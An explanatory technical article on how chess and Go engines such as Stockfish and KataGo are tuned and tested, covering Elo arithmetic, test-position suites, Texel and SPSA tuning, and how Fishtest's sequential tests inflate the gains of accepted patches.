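# Overfitting to the test harness in chess and Go engine tuning

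## How chess and Go engines work and how they are tested

A chess or Go engine is a program that chooses moves. Developers improve engines largely by trial. They change something, play the changed version against an opponent for many games, and keep the change if the score goes up. Chess programmers have worked this way for decades, with great success. But every test uses particular starting positions, a particular time limit and a particular opponent. An engine overfits to the test harness when it gets better at winning under those conditions without getting equally better at the game.

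### Inside an engine

Nearly every engine has a search, which plays out possible continuations, and an evaluation function, which scores a position without looking further ahead. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this combination to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Many engines also have a playing book, a stored set of opening moves that they play without calculating.

Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers have developed since 2008, belongs to the alpha-beta family. Its search starts from minimax: White picks the move with the highest score, assuming Black will choose the reply that makes the score lowest, and so on down the tree. The Stockfish developers estimate in their FAQ that plain minimax would not get past a depth of eight to ten half-moves, even at millions of positions a second. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose White already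 has a move that keeps the game level. If Black can win a rook in reply to White's second candidate, the search can drop that candidate without examining Black's other replies. Stockfish also uses many rules of thumb that can change the choice of move, because they cut or shorten branches that merely look poor. At depth 50 it follows about 1.5 moves per half-move, out of the 20 to 40 usually available.

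For most of computer chess history, the evaluation function was a formula that people wrote. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish turned a position into a list of features (material, pawn structure, king safety and so on), multiplied each by a weight, and added up the results. Stockfish removed this handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, in 2024, and now relies on a neural network. According to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the network is designed so that the program can update its largest layer incrementally instead of recomputing it for each position, so the search still gets through millions of positions a second.

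The same paper by Silver and colleagues introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi from games against itself. AlphaZero's network gives two outputs for a position, a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. In place of alpha-beta it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree one line at a time and averages the estimates it collects. KataGo, an open-source Go engine, works similarly. As Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets out, its search goes down the tree by choosing at each step the move c with the highest value of

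PUCT(c) = V(c) + c_PUCT × P(c) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimate so far for positions after the move, P(c) is the probability the network gave the move, N(c) is the number of times the search has tried it, and ΣN is the total of those counts for all available moves. The second term is large for moves the network rates highly and the search has barely tried, and it shrinks as the search returns to them. The usual measure of effort is visits, the number of positions the search examines before it settles on a move. Leela Chess Zero brought the approach to chess with the help of volunteers' computers. In *Personal Projects*, the programmer Gary Linscott (2018) counted 973,932 training games from 176 users in a single day.

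The two families of engine search at very different speeds. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched 80 thousand chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. The families also handle evaluation errors differently. Minimax carries a single score up from the far end of the tree, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move, whereas averaging many scores lets errors cancel. The errors don't cancel if a network misjudges a whole class of positions in the same direction.

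A tunable parameter is a number in the program that a developer can change without changing the method. Examples include the king-safety weight in the old Stockfish and c_PUCT, which Wu set at 1.1. Raising c_PUCT makes the search spread its effort over more moves instead of concentrating on those that already look best. Theory rarely gives the right value for a parameter. A weight that suits one search may also be wrong for another, which is a reason to judge the whole engine by its results. A patch is any proposed change to an engine's code, parameters or network.

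### Elo, and what a small gain costs

Developers state results in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference d between two players predicts the expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Stockfish's developers announced that version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 Elo over version 18. With d = 44 in the formula, 10^(−0.11) is 0.776, so the expected score is 1/1.776, or 56.3%. A score converts back to an Elo difference with d = 400 × log₁₀(score / (1 − score)). The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which is 58.5 points out of 100. The difference is then 400 × log₁₀(0.585/0.415), or about 60 Elo. Without the draws, the same 19 wins and 2 losses would give a difference of 391 Elo.

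The draw rate matters a great deal, and it depends on how testers set up the match. Top engines draw almost every game from a balanced position. Testers can spread the ratings out by starting games from positions that favour one side, as described in the FAQ, or by giving the engines less time.

Ratings are also relative to a pool of players. The formula uses only rating differences, so every list needs an anchor, a player whose rating is assumed, and ratings from lists with different anchors or opponents aren't comparable. Computer Chess Index (2026) gives three ratings for each version of Stockfish, and for version 15.1 they are 3488, 3596 and 3611. According to the Stockfish FAQ, other lists rated the same version above 4000. The differences between versions also vary. On Computer Chess Index, the gain from version 11 to version 12 is 168 points in one column, 105 in the next and 90 in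 the third.

The formula does not always hold for human players either. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), on the website of the international chess federation FIDE, reports that results from 53,305 tournaments between 2010 and 2014 did not match FIDE's own table of expected scores. In March 2024, FIDE compressed its rating scale to make results match the table again.

Most patches to a mature engine add very little strength, and small gains take many games to detect. A gain of two Elo raises the expected score from 50% to 50.29%, or about 2.9 extra points in a thousand games. In *Do You need more than 1000 games really?*, H. G. Muller calculated a standard deviation of 7 points for a thousand-game match with about 200 decisive games. The winner finished 36 points above an even score, a lead of about 25 Elo that chance could hardly explain, but chance could easily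 have produced a lead of 2.9 points.

The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many games. If half of all games end in draws, one game's score has a standard deviation of about 0.354, and the 95% margin of error falls to 2 Elo, or 0.00288 points per game, after (1.96 × 0.354 / 0.00288)² games, roughly 58,000. A patch truly worth 2 Elo still has only a 50% chance of clearing that margin. Raising the chance to 80% takes nearly 120,000 games.

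Testers can get more precise results from the same number of games by playing each starting position twice with colours reversed and treating the two games as one result, because much of the advantage the position gives one side then cancels out. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, this kind of pairing substantially reduces the number of games needed. In a sample result of 38,008 games from *Creating my first test*, Stockfish's guide for contributors, the margin of error is about 2.5 Elo when the games are treated separately and 1.7 when they are paired, which cuts the number of games needed by about half. Detecting a 2-Elo gain then takes somewhere between 30,000 and 60,000 games.

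### From test positions to self-play

Early testers had far fewer games than that. They often gave a program a set of positions with known best moves and counted how many it solved. Pierre Nolot's set, which circulated in the 1990s, had eleven positions from real games, all very hard for the programs of the time. Go programmers did the same. The manual of GNU Go, a free Go program, describes files of test positions in which the entry "!P13" accepts any move except P13. Such tests are quick and show a programmer exactly what went wrong, but they are a poor guide to strength. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Automated Tuning*, small sets lack variety, and a program that solves positions well doesn't necessarily do well in matches.

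Matches against rival programs measure an engine's playing strength directly, and rating lists combine their results. The Swedish Chess Computer Association began its list in 1984. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*, it ran games at 40 moves in two hours on two PCs joined by a cable. CCRL and CEGT followed in 2005. These lists let outsiders compare engines, but the Swedish pace was too slow for developers to test whether a small patch worked, because 30,000 games at four hours each would occupy one pair of machines for almost fourteen years.

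The solution was to play much faster games on many more machines. In 2013 Linscott announced the system now called Fishtest in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*. In *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework*, Marco Costalba (mcostalba), one of Stockfish's original authors, described its extensive use as the big news of Stockfish 3. A volunteer's computer fetches the current Stockfish and a patched copy, plays a batch of games between them, and uploads the results to a server, which stops the test once the evidence is strong enough. On Fishtest's short clock a 60-move game takes at most 32 seconds, so a single processor core could play 30,000 of them in eleven days. By version 16, in 2023, Stockfish's developers could test on tens of thousands of cores.

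In self-play testing, an engine plays against a close relative of itself. Go projects have used this method too. Wu let a new KataGo network replace the old one if it won at least 100 of 200 games between them. A 200-game match has a margin of error of nearly 50 Elo either way, so it can detect a large drop in strength but not a small one.

### The test harness

The test harness is everything that stays fixed around the engine when someone measures it. Fishtest is a convenient example because Stockfish's *Running Fastchess* gives a full command for playing games the way Fishtest does, and the contributor guide lists the standard time controls.

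| Part of the harness | Usual setting on Fishtest |
|---|---|
| Starting positions | a test book, in random order, each position played twice with colours reversed |
| Opponent | the current version of Stockfish |
| Time limit | 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move; patches that pass play again at 60 seconds plus 0.6 |
| Hardware | volunteers' machines, one thread per engine, 16 MB of memory for stored positions on the short clock |
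| Scoring rules | win, draw or loss, with early resignations and early draws |
| Stopping rule | a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which adds games until the evidence favours one of two hypotheses strongly enough |

A test book, unlike a playing book, is a set of positions that the tester supplies and from which both engines must start.

The scoring rules depend on the engines' own evaluations. In the sample command, an engine loses the game once its own evaluation has been at least six pawns against it for three consecutive moves. The game is drawn if, from move 34 onwards, the evaluations stay within a fifth of a pawn of equality for eight consecutive moves. A patch that rescales the evaluation can therefore change when games end and occasionally their results.

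Matches outside Fishtest also have a test harness. When AlphaZero beat Stockfish over 100 games, each side had one minute per move, and Stockfish ran on 64 threads with 1 GB of memory. The score depended on those settings as well as on the two programs.

### Overfitting, noise and deliberate trades

Overfitting to the harness means gaining score under the test's own conditions without an equal gain under other conditions. Let g(H) be the Elo gain a patch would show over an unlimited number of games under harness H. The patch overfits if g(H) is clearly larger than g(K), where K is some other set of conditions in which the engine is supposed to be good, such as a slower clock or an unrelated opponent. The two gains must be compared with care, since Elo differences shrink as draws become more common. A patch that gains 10 Elo from lopsided openings and 5 from balanced ones may have improved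 the engine equally in both.

Noise is the difference between g(H) and the result of a finite test, and it can be large. *Stockfish Family Gauntlet Series* includes 40-game matches against two builds of the same version of the engine Caissa, which differ only in the processor instructions they were compiled for. One match came out at 34% and the other at 46%, a gap of 87 Elo between programs that should be equally strong. Playing more games under the same harness reduces noise but not overfitting, because the extra games only make the estimate of g(H) more precise.

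In practice the two are easy to confuse. The sample patch in the contributor guide scored about +1.9 Elo on the short clock and +0.5 on the long one, but these figures are too imprecise to establish whether its gain shrinks with more thinking time. The difference of 1.4 has a standard error of about 1.0, even before accounting for the stopping rule, which determined the length of both runs.

Developers also knowingly give up strength in one setting to gain it in another. Stockfish prunes so heavily that it can miss short forced mates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth. Its developers explain this in their FAQ and accept it because a search that wastes less effort wins more games. Similarly, if an author expects a patch to work better at long time limits, Fishtest lets them test it at three minutes plus 1.8 seconds per move. Such a trade can produce the same results as overfitting,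 with a gain in one setting and no gain or a loss in another. The difference lies in what the developers intended and what they claim. A patch that helps only in fast games has overfitted if they present it as a general improvement to the engine, but not if they present it as an improvement for fast games.

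## Tuning methods and what each one optimises

Measuring a small gain in playing strength takes many games, so developers have often optimised something quicker to measure, such as the number of test positions an engine solves, how often it picks the same move as an expert, or how well its evaluation predicts game results. These measures tend to improve as an engine gets stronger, but a developer can also improve them without making the engine stronger.

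### Solving test positions

Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec published a test of 24 chess positions in 1982, half of them tactical and half strategic, each with a known best move. Benn and Kopec (1993), in *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, gave it to six engines. An engine earned a full point if the best move was its top choice after two minutes, and a fraction of a point if that move had been its top choice only earlier. A table converted the total into a rating, so that 13 to 16 points meant 2200 to 2399.

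Test scores had risen a great deal since 1982. Benn and Kopec suggested that the engines and their hardware had improved, or that programmers had tuned their engines to the test's 24 positions, and both could be true. Four of the six engines also had ratings on the Swedish list, and the test overrated all four by 173 to 262 points. Benn and Kopec still considered the test useful for a quick estimate because it ranked the engines in the same order as the list, but this is weak support because there were only four engines and two of them tied on the test.

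Another popular set was *Win at Chess*, 300 positions from a 1945 book by Fred Reinfeld. In *A Test Suite for Chess Programs*, Lang and Smith (1993) report that the chess machine Deep Thought solved 297 of a possible 299, so a much stronger engine could have solved only two more. They considered the positions good for testing sharp tactics and little else. They also describe a test by J. B. Nielsen that predicted the Swedish ratings of 46 chess computers with a typical error of about 80 points, but rated Deep Thought 379 points too low. Lang and Smith suspected that Nielsen's scoring worked only for machines within a narrow range of strength.

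Different test sets can give the same engine different ratings. In BBChess's *EPD test 03.08.2005* (2005), three sets produced estimated ratings of 2575, 2371 and 2355 for BBChess. ChessBase's *IM Daniel Kopec dies at 62* reprints the Bratko-Kopec positions with the remark that the test has lost its significance.

Some developers have tuned their engines on test positions. Lang and Smith report that the programmers of Socrates II took positions their engine could already solve and adjusted the search to solve them faster, assuming that a stronger engine would need less time. David-Tabibi, Koppel and Netanyahu (2010), in *Optimizing Selective Search in Chess*, used a similar measure with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate settings, favours the better ones, and recombines and mutates them. They started from random values for 18 search parameters of the engine Falcon.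 Falcon searched 879 tactical positions with each candidate, and a candidate's fitness was higher the fewer positions Falcon examined before finding the right moves.

After 50 generations, the best candidate solved 652 of the 879 positions at five seconds each, against 645 for the hand-tuned Falcon. David-Tabibi and colleagues didn't find this surprising, since they had tuned the candidate on the same positions, so they also played matches. The candidate scored 71.4% against ten engines with random settings and beat Falcon by 152.5 to 147.5, which is level within a margin of error of 30 to 40 Elo. Tuning on positions had therefore matched eight years of manual work to within that margin, but the seven extra solutions were no evidence that the candidate was stronger than Falcon.

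In *Tuning search parameters*, a 2022 forum thread by Jonathan McDermid, a poster recalled a later attempt by the developer of the engine Mantissa, who had collected perhaps several hundred thousand positions in which Mantissa had missed the only good move. The developer tuned the engine to play as many of them correctly as possible, but its general playing strength reportedly did not improve. This account is second-hand, and the poster was unsure of the details. The result is plausible, though, because settings that find a rare saving move may waste time in positions where several moves are good enough.

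### Matching expert moves

Games between strong players supply far more positions than any test set, along with the move played in each. Arthur Samuel used such moves in the second version of his checkers program, which he described in 1967. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, his method counted how often each evaluation feature rated another move above the expert's.

The Deep Thought team at Carnegie Mellon University applied the idea to chess in 1988. Andreas Nowatzyk, who wrote the tuning program, explained it in notes that Jim Ablett reposted in *Deep Thought's eval tuning program*. The evaluation was a weighted sum of roughly 100 features, which the team tuned on 868 grandmaster games. They threw out the loser's moves and the first few moves of each game. For each remaining position, Deep Thought searched every legal move three half-moves deep, and the program recorded the features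 of the position at the end of the best line.

Ideally, the evaluation after the winner's move would be higher than after any other. To push the weights that way, the program took Deep Thought's current evaluations as targets, added a small bonus to the target for the winner's move, and spread an equal deduction over the alternatives. It then used least squares to find the weights that minimised the sum of squared differences between the evaluations and these targets. The team repeated this until the number of matching moves stopped rising.

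Deep Thought matched more grandmaster moves but did not play much better. Nowatzyk concluded that agreement with grandmasters and better play "were not really the same thing". The team then made the bonus depend on how badly the evaluation had missed the winner's move. Deep Thought matched more moves and played slightly better, though more erratically. The scores for good and bad moves also drifted closer together, and the team had to add a correction to keep them apart. The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 cycles, but the number of matches peaked after 20 to 30, so in the later cycles the engine got better at predicting grandmaster moves while its play got no better or declined.

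The gap has several causes. A grandmaster often has more than one good move, and the method treats all but one of them as mistakes. Some features came up so rarely in the 868 games that their weights could settle on wrong values. Deep Thought also searched at least nine half-moves deep in real games, but the tuning searched only three because the team lacked computing time. Deeper searches during tuning gave better results. Lang and Smith also point out that grandmaster moves are a poor standard for any engine that plays better than the grandmasters.

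Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried Deep Thought's approach in 1990 on the checkers program Chinook. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, nothing they tried was as good as their hand-set weights. This failure doesn't rule out move matching. *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search* (Hoki and Kaneko, 2014) kept expert moves as the target but adjusted the weights so that the search would choose those moves, which removes part of the mismatch between tuning and play.

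### Texel tuning

A developer can tune an engine using game results instead of expert moves. Peter Österlund made this approach popular in chess in 2014, when he described how he tuned his engine Texel. *Texel's Tuning Method* starts with 64,000 very fast games between recent versions of the engine. Österlund extracts nearly every position, about 8.8 million, and labels each one with the final result of its game. The engine then scores each position with a quiescence search, a short search that follows captures and similar forcing moves until the position is quiet.

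The quantity to minimise is the average squared error of these scores as forecasts of the results:

E = (1/N) × Σ (Rᵢ − σ(qᵢ))², with σ(q) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−K × q / 400))

Here N is the number of positions, Rᵢ is the result (1 if White won, ½ for a draw, 0 if Black won), and qᵢ is the score from White's side in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The function σ has the same shape as the Elo formula and turns a score into an expected result. K is a scaling constant, which Österlund fitted once, getting 1.13, and then held fixed.

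Suppose only White has the bishop pair in each of three positions, and the bonus for it rises from 0 to 30 centipawns. With K = 1.13, the errors change as follows.

| Result | Score, bonus 0 | Forecast | Squared error | Score, bonus 30 | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White won (1) | +20 | 0.532 | 0.2186 | +50 | 0.581 | 0.1759 |
| Draw (½) | −40 | 0.435 | 0.0042 | −10 | 0.484 | 0.0003 |
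| Black won (0) | −60 | 0.404 | 0.1629 | −30 | 0.451 | 0.2037 |
| Average (E) | | | 0.1286 | | | 0.1266 |

The forecast for the lost game gets worse, but the other two improve by more, so the tuner keeps the higher bonus. Österlund's program adjusts each parameter in turn, one unit up or down at a time, until no single step reduces E. It could tune around 400 parameters in about six hours because it played no new games.

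Österlund checked the tuning by playing games afterwards, using 32,000 for each measurement. Seven rounds of tuning gained 99.6 Elo in total. This is strong evidence that fitting an evaluation to game results can improve an engine, at least at a fast time control of one second plus 0.08 seconds per move. He used that time control for the checks and gave it as his example for the training games. He wasn't sure whether the gain was so large because the method was good or because Texel's evaluation had been bad.

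His largest single gain, 39.4 Elo, came from adding back positions where the quiescence score differed greatly from the score of the full search. He had at first excluded them from the data because he thought they would only add noise. His explanation was that the engine evaluates such positions all the time when it plays, so it needs to get them right on average.

E does not depend on why a side won, which was Österlund's biggest concern. A feature can be common in won games without helping to win them. For example, Texel's tuned values included a middlegame penalty of 128 centipawns for a white queen on b7. Österlund thought the likely explanation was that a queen on b7 early in the game has usually just taken a "poisoned" pawn, and Black is about to win a pawn back. The penalty improves the average forecast, but it is badly wrong when the queen goes to b7 for a good reason.

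Tuning on an engine's own games can also reinforce its weaknesses. For example, if the engine can't force checkmate with a bishop and knight, its games with that ending finish as draws, and the fit favours scoring the ending as a draw.

Other developers saw similar effects. In *How Do You Automatically Tune Your Evaluation Tables*, the 2014 forum thread where Österlund first posted his method, mvk, who wrote the engine Floyd, said that the ice cream effect was certainly there and was recognisable when Floyd pushed a white pawn to h6. He still called tuning on game results a big win overall.

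### Slow Chess and its missing counterexamples

*Automatic Tuning & Learning for Slow Chess Blitz Classic* describes such tuning in detail. The engine's developer began with a public set of quiet positions labelled with results, and a tuner that adjusted each value in small steps as long as the total squared error kept falling. He expected little improvement because he had already spent a lot of time tuning by hand. After he replaced some of the values, the engine appeared to gain 20 Elo in 1,000 games played overnight. Version 1.9, with more tuned values, was 40 to 50 Elo stronger than version 1.8.

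Next he sped up the tuner, which could then measure the error on 750,000 positions in under a tenth of a second. Tuning everything at once added about 25 Elo, and using a larger set of positions added another 30. He then generated his own positions from games between strong engines and from games that Slow Chess played against other engines and itself. A week of alternating between new games and retuning added about 25 more. By version 2.2, he estimated that tuned values had gained almost 200 Elo in total in self-play, and he expected a smaller gain on rating lists.

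He also warned that overfitting is "definitely a real issue". The tuner started to reward knights on the edge of the board, where they are usually poorly placed. He guessed that the engines in the training games mostly put a knight there only when it helped, for instance in an attack on the king, so the data had many good edge knights and few bad ones. Similarly, the value for being able to move a knight to an outpost, an advanced square where pawns can't easily chase it away, started out almost as high as the value for already having a knight there.

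Additional training games brought the second value down to a more reasonable level. In the table for version 2.3, the largest bonus for a knight on an outpost is 30, and the largest for being able to move one there is 17. The value of edge knights on the middle ranks also fell, but by less.

Games played by the engine itself can help because the engine acts on its own mistakes. If it overrates edge knights, it will put knights on the edge for no good reason and lose some of those games, which gives the tuner the bad examples it lacked. Miguel Ballicora, who wrote Gaviota, had made the same argument in the 2014 thread with a more extreme case. A database would contain few games that could correct an engine that preferred two knights to a queen, but the engine would steer towards that exchange in its own games. Ballicora had no proof, but suggested starting with a broad database and switching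 later to the engine's own games.

The Slow Chess account is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. The developer didn't measure how much the odd knight values had weakened the engine, and the new games changed many other values at the same time. He found that correcting strange values by hand was usually not worth the trouble, partly because a value that looks wrong may compensate for another. Even after all the gains, he was not confident that his evaluation was getting closer to the truth about good play.

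### Why a better fit can play worse

Tuning on too little data can weaken an engine. In *Why computing K that minimizes the sigmoid func. value?*, mvk reported that Floyd lost about 10 Elo when retuned on 20,000 positions from grandmaster games, and about 20 when retuned on 150,000. The choice of sample made little difference when he later used a million positions at a time. He split ten million positions from computer games into ten equal sets and tuned a separate version of Floyd on each. The final errors were almost identical, and the ten versions finished between +3 and −7 Elo in a tournament of 110,000 games, with a margin of about 4 either way. He concluded that there was probably no real difference in strength among them.

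Neither more positions of the same kind nor a check on positions held back from tuning solves the problem of the edge knights. David, Koppel and Netanyahu tuned a small engine's evaluation to imitate the scores of a stronger one (*Genetic Algorithms for Mentor-Assisted Evaluation Function Optimization*, 2008). The average error was 28 centipawns in training and 30 on 5,000 fresh positions, so the tuner had not merely memorised its data. The tuned engine was also strong. But both sets of positions came from grandmaster games, so neither would have revealed an error that matters only in positions grandmasters avoid.

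Parameters that depend on one another make such errors harder to see. Suppose rooks on open files and rooks with many available moves appear together in nearly all the training positions. Weights of 20 and 20 then give almost the same scores, and almost the same E, as weights of 40 and 0. But in a game, the engine may have to choose between keeping a rook on an open file and giving it more moves elsewhere, and the two sets of weights can then lead to different moves.

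The dependence can also keep a tuner from finding better values. David and colleagues note that raising three parameters often makes an engine worse unless a fourth rises too. A tuner that changes one value at a time can then get stuck. The Slow Chess developer sometimes changed several values by hand, retuned everything, and reached a lower error than before.

Andrew Grant's *Evaluation & Tuning in Chess Engines* (2020) describes a related problem in his engine, Ethereal, which has ordinary evaluation terms and a "complexity" term meant to reduce their effect. Tuning all of them together barely reduced the error, and Grant attributed this to their competing aims. He gained about 7 Elo by adding some ten million self-play positions to the data set and tuning only the ordinary terms.

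Texel tuning also leaves out the main search. E weights every recorded position equally, so an evaluation that is 100 centipawns too high in one rare kind of position barely changes the average error. But a single misjudged position can decide a minimax search, and the search tends to favour lines that lead to such positions because their scores are too high.

The search can also make an evaluation error harmless. The Slow Chess evaluation sometimes shows a lead of six pawns in a drawn endgame, and searching deeper corrects much of this. A large error may therefore not affect results, while a small one in positions the engine can aim for may lose games. The best search settings also depend on the evaluation, which is why David-Tabibi and colleagues expected their method to produce different settings for every engine.

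### Tuning on game results

Black-box tuning avoids these problems by changing some parameters, playing games and looking only at the results. It works for search parameters as well as evaluation weights, and the results reflect every interaction between them. It optimises the engine's score under a particular test harness, which is much closer to playing strength than the earlier targets but still not the same.

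Stockfish uses a method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. As Stockfish's *Contributor Guidelines* explain, each step plays two games between a copy of the engine with the parameter slightly raised and a copy with it slightly lowered. Then it updates the parameter:

new value = old value + c_k × r_k × (wins − losses)

Here c_k is the size of the change in step k, r_k sets how far the parameter moves in response, and the wins and losses are those of the copy with the raised value. For example, with a king-safety weight of 50, c_k = 4 and r_k = 0.01, a copy with 54 plays a copy with 46. If the copy with 54 wins one game and draws the other, the new weight is 50 + 4 × 0.01 × 1 = 50.04. A loss and a draw would instead lower the weight to 49.96.

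Both numbers shrink as the run goes on, so that the parameter moves quickly at first and then settles:

c_k = c₀ / (1 + k)^γ, a_k = a₀ / (A + 1 + k)^α, r_k = a_k / c_k²

The constants c₀, a₀, A, α and γ control how fast this happens. With many parameters, SPSA randomly raises or lowers each one in the same two games, so a step takes no more games than with a single parameter.

Each step is almost pure noise. Suppose the copy with 54 would score 50.5% against the copy with 46 in the long run, a difference of about 3.5 Elo. Wins minus losses then average 0.02 per two-game step, with a standard deviation of about 1 if half the games are drawn. With a constant step size, the expected movement in the right direction would equal one standard deviation of the random movement only after 2,500 steps, or 5,000 games.

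The Stockfish guide warns that tuning many values at once tends to produce random changes, and that values the engine rarely uses may barely change. It recommends Fishtest's long time control for values that should still work well when the engine has more thinking time, and shorter games for quick approximations.

CLOP, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2011, records the parameter values and result of every game, fits a curved surface that estimates the chance of winning for any combination of values, and plays further games in the region where that chance looks highest. Like SPSA, it needs many games. Österlund guessed that tuning Texel's 400 parameters with CLOP would take at least ten years to give reliable results. Thomas Petzke, who wrote iCE, reported in the 2014 thread that a genetic algorithm based on game results had used more than 700,000 games to gain about 5 Elo, though Petzke thought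 the earlier values were already good.

Such a run can still produce the wrong values, even though it uses real games. Jon Dart, who wrote Arasan, described his experience with CLOP earlier in Likens's thread. He tuned only a few parameters at a time and gave each run 40,000 games or more. He then played about 35,000 new games with the final values in his standard test, and "fairly often" the changes failed. CLOP picks the values that look best in its own data, and some of them look best only by luck.

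## How a change is accepted, and why accepted gains are overstated

Jon Dart played tens of thousands of new games with CLOP's values and found that some had only done well by luck. Stockfish's developers make this kind of testing compulsory. According to Stockfish's documentation, every patch that changes how the engine searches must go through Fishtest. Fishtest keeps out most bad patches, but the good ones usually look better in the test than they are.

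### From submission to merge

An author first checks Fishtest's history in case somebody has already tried the idea. According to Stockfish's contributor guide, each test should cover one idea, in as little code as possible. The patch then has to pass two stages on Fishtest, the first on the short clock and the second on the long one. If it passes both, the author proposes merging it into Stockfish. The maintainers can still refuse, for example if the patch adds a lot of code for a small gain.

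The short stage saves computing time because most ideas fail, and short games can reject them with much less computation. A long game takes one processor core about three minutes, six times as long as a short one, according to estimates in the Fishtest FAQ on Stockfish's official wiki. The long stage then checks whether a gain found in the short stage survives when both engines have more time.

Values from a tuning run go through the same two stages. For hand tuning, the FAQ suggests playing 20,000 games with each of a few candidate values and submitting the one that looks best. Those games are used only to pick a candidate, which is then accepted or rejected based on new games.

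The two stages must also test the same code. In May 2026 a developer reverted a merged patch because the two tests linked in its proposal were for different changes (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641*, 2026).

### The sequential test

Each stage is a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). Under the first hypothesis, H0, the patch's gain is e₀, and under the second, H1, it is a larger gain e₁. As results arrive, the server updates the log-likelihood ratio:

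LLR = ln( P(results | H1) / P(results | H0) )

The patch passes when the LLR reaches +2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94. These bounds come from error rates of 5%, since ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94. At the upper bound, the results are 19 times as likely under H1 as under H0. A patch that fits H1 passes 95% of the time, so a patch that fits H0 passes 95%/19 = 5% of the time.

Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes how the server scores games in colour-reversed pairs, each of which has five possible scores, from 0 to 2 points. The calculation assumes that each score has the same probability on every volunteer's machine, and the server uses a chi-squared test to find machines whose results deviate too far.

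Second, Fishtest states e₀ and e₁ in normalised Elo, which measures a gain relative to the noise in the results:

normalised Elo = 347.4 × (s − ½) / σ

Here s is the average score per game and σ is the standard deviation of one game's score, which the server estimates from the pairs. The constant, 800/ln 10, makes normalised and ordinary Elo agree for small differences if there are no draws and the games are independent. Draws and pairing both reduce σ, so the same average score gives a higher normalised Elo. This scale is useful because the expected length of a test depends only on e₀, e₁ and the patch's true normalised gain, whatever the draw rate or test book.

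Fishtest treats the LLR as a random walk with a steady drift. In that approximation, after n games with a measured gain of e,

LLR ≈ n × (e₁ − e₀) × (e − m) / 347.4², where m = (e₀ + e₁)/2

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) rises while the measured gain is above m, the midpoint between the hypothesized gains e₀ and e₁, and falls while it is below. In 2025, e₀ and e₁ were 0 and 2 for the short stage and 0.5 and 2.5 for the long one, so the midpoints were 1 and 1.5. With e₁ − e₀ = 2, a patch with true gain e passes a stage with probability 1/(1 + 19^(m − e)).

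| True gain (normalised Elo) | Passes short stage | Passes long stage | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3% | 0.06% | 0.0002% |
| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |

The last column assumes that the patch has the same normalised gain on both clocks.

A short-stage test takes about 160,000 games on average if the true gain is exactly 0 or 2, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 327,000. The reduction is even larger for patches that are clearly good or bad. In return, authors must let the stopping rule determine when the test ends. According to the guide, they may stop a standard test themselves only if they find a critical bug very early in the run.

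### A patch from May 2025

In May 2025 Stockfish accepted a patch by FauziAkram that made a penalty in the search depend on depth. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250513-1847* (2025) reproduces the patch's results, and the forum thread *Stockfish* adds the Elo figures. The margins of error and the normalised Elo below are calculated from the counts of game pairs.

| | Short stage | Long stage |
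|---|---|---|
| Games | 31,648 | 177,720 |
| Wins, losses, draws | 8,358, 8,050, 15,240 | 45,524, 44,920, 87,276 |
| Elo | +3.38 | +1.18 |
| 95% margin, ignoring the stopping rule | ±1.9 | ±0.8 |
| Normalised Elo | 6.66 | 2.50 |
| H0 and H1 (normalised Elo) | 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 2.5 |
| Final LLR | 2.97 | 2.95 |

On the short clock, the patched engine scored 8,358 + 7,620 = 15,978 points from 31,648 games, or 0.50487 per game. With σ = 0.2537, the normalised gain is 347.4 × 0.00487/0.2537, or about 6.66. The LLR is then 31,648 × 2 × (6.66 − 1)/347.4² = 2.97, which matches the recorded value. The long stage had a much smaller gain to confirm and needed more than five times as many games. At three minutes each, those games would take one core about a year.

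The two gains are measurements of the same patch, so they cannot be added to get 4.56 Elo. The drop from 3.38 to 1.18 also does not prove that the patch helps less on a slower clock. The difference is about two standard errors, which would normally be suggestive, but the way the tests end inflates the first figure more than the second.

### How the stopping rule inflates a result

A test that passes stops at an LLR of about 2.94. Putting that value into the formula above and solving for the measured gain gives

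e ≈ m + 177,700/n

The length of a passing test therefore determines the measured gain. A patch that passes the short stage after 10,000 games must have a measured gain of about 19 normalised Elo, and one that passes after 100,000 games must have a gain of about 2.8. The May 2025 patch passed after 31,648 games, so its measured gain had to be close to 6.6. A patch tends to pass sooner if it is good or if its results are lucky.

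Among patches that pass the short stage, the size of the measured gain doesn't help to tell a worthless patch from one that is truly worth 2 normalised Elo. The LLR drifts down for the worthless patch and up for the good one, at the same speed. Because the bounds are also symmetric, worthless patches that pass take as long on average as good ones and show the same range of gains. The average passing result is about 2.7 normalised Elo in both cases, which overstates the good patch's gain by about a third and is entirely due to luck for the worthless one.

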